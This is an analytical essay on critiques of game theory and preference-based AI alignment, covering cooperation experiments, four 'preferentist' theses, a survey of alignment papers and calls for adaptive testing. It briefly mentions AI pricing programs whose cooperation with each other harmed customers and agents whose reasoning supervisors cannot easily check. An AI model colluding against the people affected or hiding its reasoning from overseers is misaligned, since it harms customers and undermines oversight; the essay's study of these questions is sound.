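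Large societies have courts, fines and reputations to encourage cooperation. Amadae's deeper disagreement with game theory is over whether people need such incentives to keep their agreements. People often cooperate even in one-round prisoner's dilemmas, where nobody can punish them for defecting, so incentives can't fully explain cooperation. Institutions still can't rely on goodwill alone, because people in these games defect more often than they cooperate.

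### Whether lessons in game theory make people less cooperative

Amadae also makes the testable claim that students who master the prisoner's dilemma "will learn to limit their horizons regarding legitimate action".

Early studies seemed to support this. *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* describes an experiment by Marwell and Ames in which people could contribute to a shared fund. First-year graduate students in economics gave 20% of their money, compared with an average of about 49% in eleven other runs. Mind Hacks' *Does studying economics make you more selfish?* (2013) reports a 1993 prisoner's dilemma experiment in which economics students defected 60% of the time, compared with 39% for other students. Part of the gap came from the larger share of men in economics, but a difference remained after the researchers controlled for sex.

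Girardi points out in *Does studying economics make you selfish and conservative?* that such comparisons can't show whether economics makes people selfish or selfish people choose economics. In *The rapid evolution of homo economicus*, Ifcher and Zarghamee (2018) separated these explanations by assigning lessons at random. Their 276 students played four games, read a short lesson on a screen and played the games again. One lesson explained that economists assume people are self-interested and maximise their own payments, and used this assumption to solve two of the games. A control lesson explained how economists represent games in tables and diagrams.

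| | Self-interest lesson: before | After | Control lesson: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defected in the prisoner's dilemma | 59% | 82% | 63% | 74% |
| Offered in the ultimatum game, out of $20 | $8.76 | $4.70 | $8.37 | $7.76 |
| Gave to a recipient with no say, out of $20 | $4.89 | $3.10 | $5.07 | $4.72 |
| Contributed to a shared fund, out of $20 | $6.99 | $5.99 | $6.83 | $6.45 |

The lesson clearly reduced what students offered in the ultimatum game and what they gave away. Its extra effect on defection was borderline (p = 0.055), though stronger among students who answered every comprehension question correctly. There was no clear effect on contributions. A third lesson, about how people actually play such games, had almost no effect. All three lessons were about game theory, so the assumption of self-interest probably mattered more than the mathematics.

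Students who read the self-interest lesson didn't earn more from their lower ultimatum offers. The share of offers that responders accepted fell from 82% to 66%, which cancelled out the gain from keeping more of the money. The responders earned about half as much as those in the control group.

The lesson was headed "How to play games such as those you just played", so some students may simply have followed instructions. Following instructions is less likely to explain the smaller gifts, because the lesson didn't discuss the game in which students gave them. But the students played again within the hour, so the experiment can't show whether the effect lasts.

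The best evidence on whole courses, however, comes from *Does studying economics make you selfish?* (Girardi, Mamunuru and colleagues, 2024), which compared changes in students' behaviour across four intermediate microeconomics courses and found no discernible effect on self-interest or on how selfish students believed others to be. These students had probably already taken an introductory course, so an earlier effect is possible. A lesson in self-interest can change how people play soon afterwards, but the evidence that it changes their character is weak.

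### Strategic reasoning built into AI

In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast interview *What Would It Take to Actually Trust Each Other?* (2026), Amadae extends her argument to AI. She argues that people program AI to be a strategic actor because they believe they are in an AI arms race, and that the AI's behaviour then confirms their belief. The organisation's written summary, *The World That Game Theory Built*, warns that AI in hiring, healthcare, courts and finance could make this way of thinking permanent.

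The summary overstates the case against game theory. It lists as a core assumption that if one person gets more, another gets less, which is true only in zero-sum games. Amadae suggests, as a way out, asking whether you would cooperate if the other person already had. The answer to that question distinguishes a stag hunt from a prisoner's dilemma. She also reports that her students in Finland simply cooperate and credits the country's high level of trust, but a classroom anecdote can't rule out other explanations.

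The summary also describes AI systems as tireless optimisers that feel no guilt about ruthless strategy. The models in the previous section's experiments varied more than that. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated, while Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated even in the last round. A developer's choices therefore affect how strategic a model is. The pricing experiments are closer to what Amadae fears, because each firm has a reason to tell its program to maximise profit and no reason to protect customers. But the harm there came from sellers cooperating with each other, so more trust between the programs would not have helped.

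### Four theses about preferences

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make a philosophical version of the charge. They use the word "preferentist" for a group of ideas that guide much of alignment research, and identify four theses:

| Thesis | Main objection | Alternative |
|---|---|---|
| People roughly maximise a utility function that represents their preferences. | People make systematic errors, and build their preferences from reasons and values. | Model people's limited time and attention, and learn what their value words mean. |
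| Rational agents maximise expected utility, and designers should build and analyse AI accordingly. | Rationality doesn't require this, and the theory doesn't say which preferences are acceptable. | Build tools whose preferences are consistent only within their task. |
| AI that serves one person should satisfy that person's preferences. | Preferences change and depend on context. | Hold the AI to the standards of a good assistant. |
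| AI that serves many people should satisfy their combined preferences. | Combined preferences may not track people's welfare or what is morally acceptable. | Agree on different standards for different systems. |

The first thesis is about people and the second about rationality, so someone can reject one and keep the other. The objection to the second relies partly on the weakness of money-pump arguments. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues don't claim to refute any of the four theses decisively, and acknowledge that the first has been "wildly successful" as a foundation for economics.

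They mainly propose that an AI system should meet standards suited to its social role, and that everyone with a stake in the system should negotiate those standards. Suppose a student asks for a finished essay. A machine that satisfies her preference would write it, as would a good ghostwriter, but a good tutor would help her write it herself. On this view, the right behaviour depends on the machine's role, which her preference doesn't settle.

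This gives developers a clearer target than "human values", but the negotiation brings back some of the problems it was meant to avoid. Students, parents and schools may want different standards for a tutor, and those with more power may get their way. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues prefer agreement to adding up preferences because it respects people as individuals, but people with conflicting interests still need a procedure for reaching one.

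The proposal also doesn't require developers to stop maximising a number. They could ask raters whether an answer meets the standard for a tutor, instead of which answer they prefer, and train a reward model on the replies. That would change what the reward measures but not the training method. It would also avoid treating a judgement about one standard, such as harmlessness, as the rater's overall preference, a mistake that Zhi-Xuan and colleagues identify.

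### A survey of 94 alignment papers

Smart and colleagues tried to measure how common such assumptions are by having two team members rate each of 94 papers on value alignment. They found that 79% of the papers neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them, and 87% used utility maximisation, explicitly or implicitly. Only 3% gave a "thick" account of values, which describes them within a particular society, while 66% gave a "thin" one, which treats them only as a means of evaluating and calculating.

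These papers don't represent all alignment research. Smart and colleagues began with four influential works on language assistants and learning from human feedback, collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cited them, and kept those in which values were central. This method would have favoured work on preferences over work on interpretability, debate or shutdown. Smart and colleagues acknowledge that utility maximisation is inherent in training on human feedback, so the 87% is partly a result of how they selected the papers.

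The ratings also vary in reliability. Smart and colleagues put average agreement between raters at around 85%, but the fifteen figures they report average about 70%. Raters agreed 84% of the time on whether a paper used utility maximisation and 86% of the time on whether it treated values as preferences or principles. They agreed only 53% of the time on whether an account was thin or thick, so the 66% and 3% figures mean little.

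Even the 79% figure is uncertain. Raters agreed 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values, but two people who each said "no" to 79% of the papers at random would agree 67% of the time. The survey is still good evidence that many papers in this part of the field leave values undefined.

Smart and colleagues also argue that anyone who uses preference optimisation must believe that values are individual, static and reducible to a single quantity. A passage they quote counts against this. "Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback", OpenAI's 2022 paper and one of the four starting works, states that its method aligned the model to a particular group's preferences "rather than any broader notion of 'human values'". An engineer can use a simple model of values without believing that it describes everything people care about. The harm comes when a company then presents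 the product as aligned with human values in general.

### "As if" models and trained objectives

Economists often reply that the theory only requires people to behave as if they maximised utility. A model of shoppers can predict sales without describing what goes on in anyone's head. *The Problem of Apparently Irrational AI* (2026) similarly recommends explaining a language model's behaviour as rational when that is useful, and looking for another kind of explanation when it isn't. It draws on how social scientists have dealt with puzzling behaviour in other cultures.

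This defence works for predictions, which researchers can check and discard. It is weaker for training, because the numbers then shape the system's behaviour. For example, the chatbot that left out the Pell Grant would harm poorer students even if nobody believed its reward described them.

Another defence of game theory is that developers train AI agents on numerical objectives, so the idea of a payoff-maximiser may fit them better than it fits people. In the teams that Rauba and colleagues describe, each agent has read different text, its parameters are hard to interpret, and it may not reveal its reasoning, so a supervisor can't easily check what it is doing. Designers of earlier multi-agent systems could assume that all the agents shared a goal. That assumption is no longer safe, so it is a sensible precaution to model an agent as an economist models a self-interested employee.

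The assumption that a trained agent will pursue its reward remains a precaution rather than a description of how agents behave. An agent trained on a reward need not pursue it afterwards, and the coding agents in Vaid's experiments responded to signs of permission as well as to success. Smart and colleagues also question the evidence from *Utility Engineering* that capable models' choices fit a utility function. They ask why this should surprise anyone when developers train models with methods from utility theory. But that training mostly scores answers to users' requests, while the tests asked models to choose between events in the world. The training did not guarantee consistent choices in the tests, so those choices are still evidence about the models.

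### The complaint that AI research ignores other agents

Trivedi and colleagues make almost the opposite complaint, that mainstream AI research pays too little attention to strategic interaction. Developers train language models on a fixed body of text, improve them with a fixed reward model and measure them on fixed tests. None of these responds to the language model, but people, institutions and other programs do once the developer releases it.

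Suppose Anna trains a program to play matching pennies, using records in which Ben shows heads 60% of the time. The program learns always to show heads, which would average 0.2 a round on those records. Once Ben notices, he always shows tails and the program loses 1 a round. The more fully a program exploits a pattern in its data, the more reason others have to change that pattern. Trivedi and colleagues call such optimisation self-undermining.

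People can also adapt in ways nobody intends. In another of their examples, junior radiologists learn from scans that an AI has already marked, while senior ones lose practice at reading scans alone. Doctors increasingly confirm what the AI suggests, and the AI learns from their confirmations. The AI's measured agreement with doctors could rise even as the doctors become worse at finding what it misses.

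Trivedi and colleagues object to the obvious solution of training AI to predict how others will respond. They argue that there is no data on how people will react to a system that has never existed, and that people may also react to the predictions. They add that accurate prediction would not make a decision legitimate, because people in an open society expect to be able to challenge decisions that affect them. Here they share some of Amadae's concerns, although they use game theory to make their case.

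They also reject the idea that competition will produce cooperative AI without special effort. Cooperation evolves when the same partners meet repeatedly, can recognise one another and can punish cheats. AI agents often deal with strangers, and a developer can retrain an agent or release it under another name. Amadae doubted the repeated prisoner's dilemma as a model of politics because the same conditions for cooperation are absent there.

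Trivedi and colleagues predict that a superintelligence built in the usual way is unlikely to be cooperative, but some recent evidence counts against this. The language models that Chirra and colleagues tested wrote programs that cooperated well with unfamiliar partners. However, those partners shared a reward and ran fixed programs, while Trivedi and colleagues are concerned with people and firms that have their own interests and keep adapting.

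Trivedi and colleagues propose testing AI systems with partners and opponents that adapt to them. This is harder than running a fixed benchmark, because the score depends on how the others learn and how far ahead they reason. Two laboratories that made different choices about these could rank the same models differently. Trivedi and colleagues know of no test that both includes realistic adaptation and gives comparable scores.
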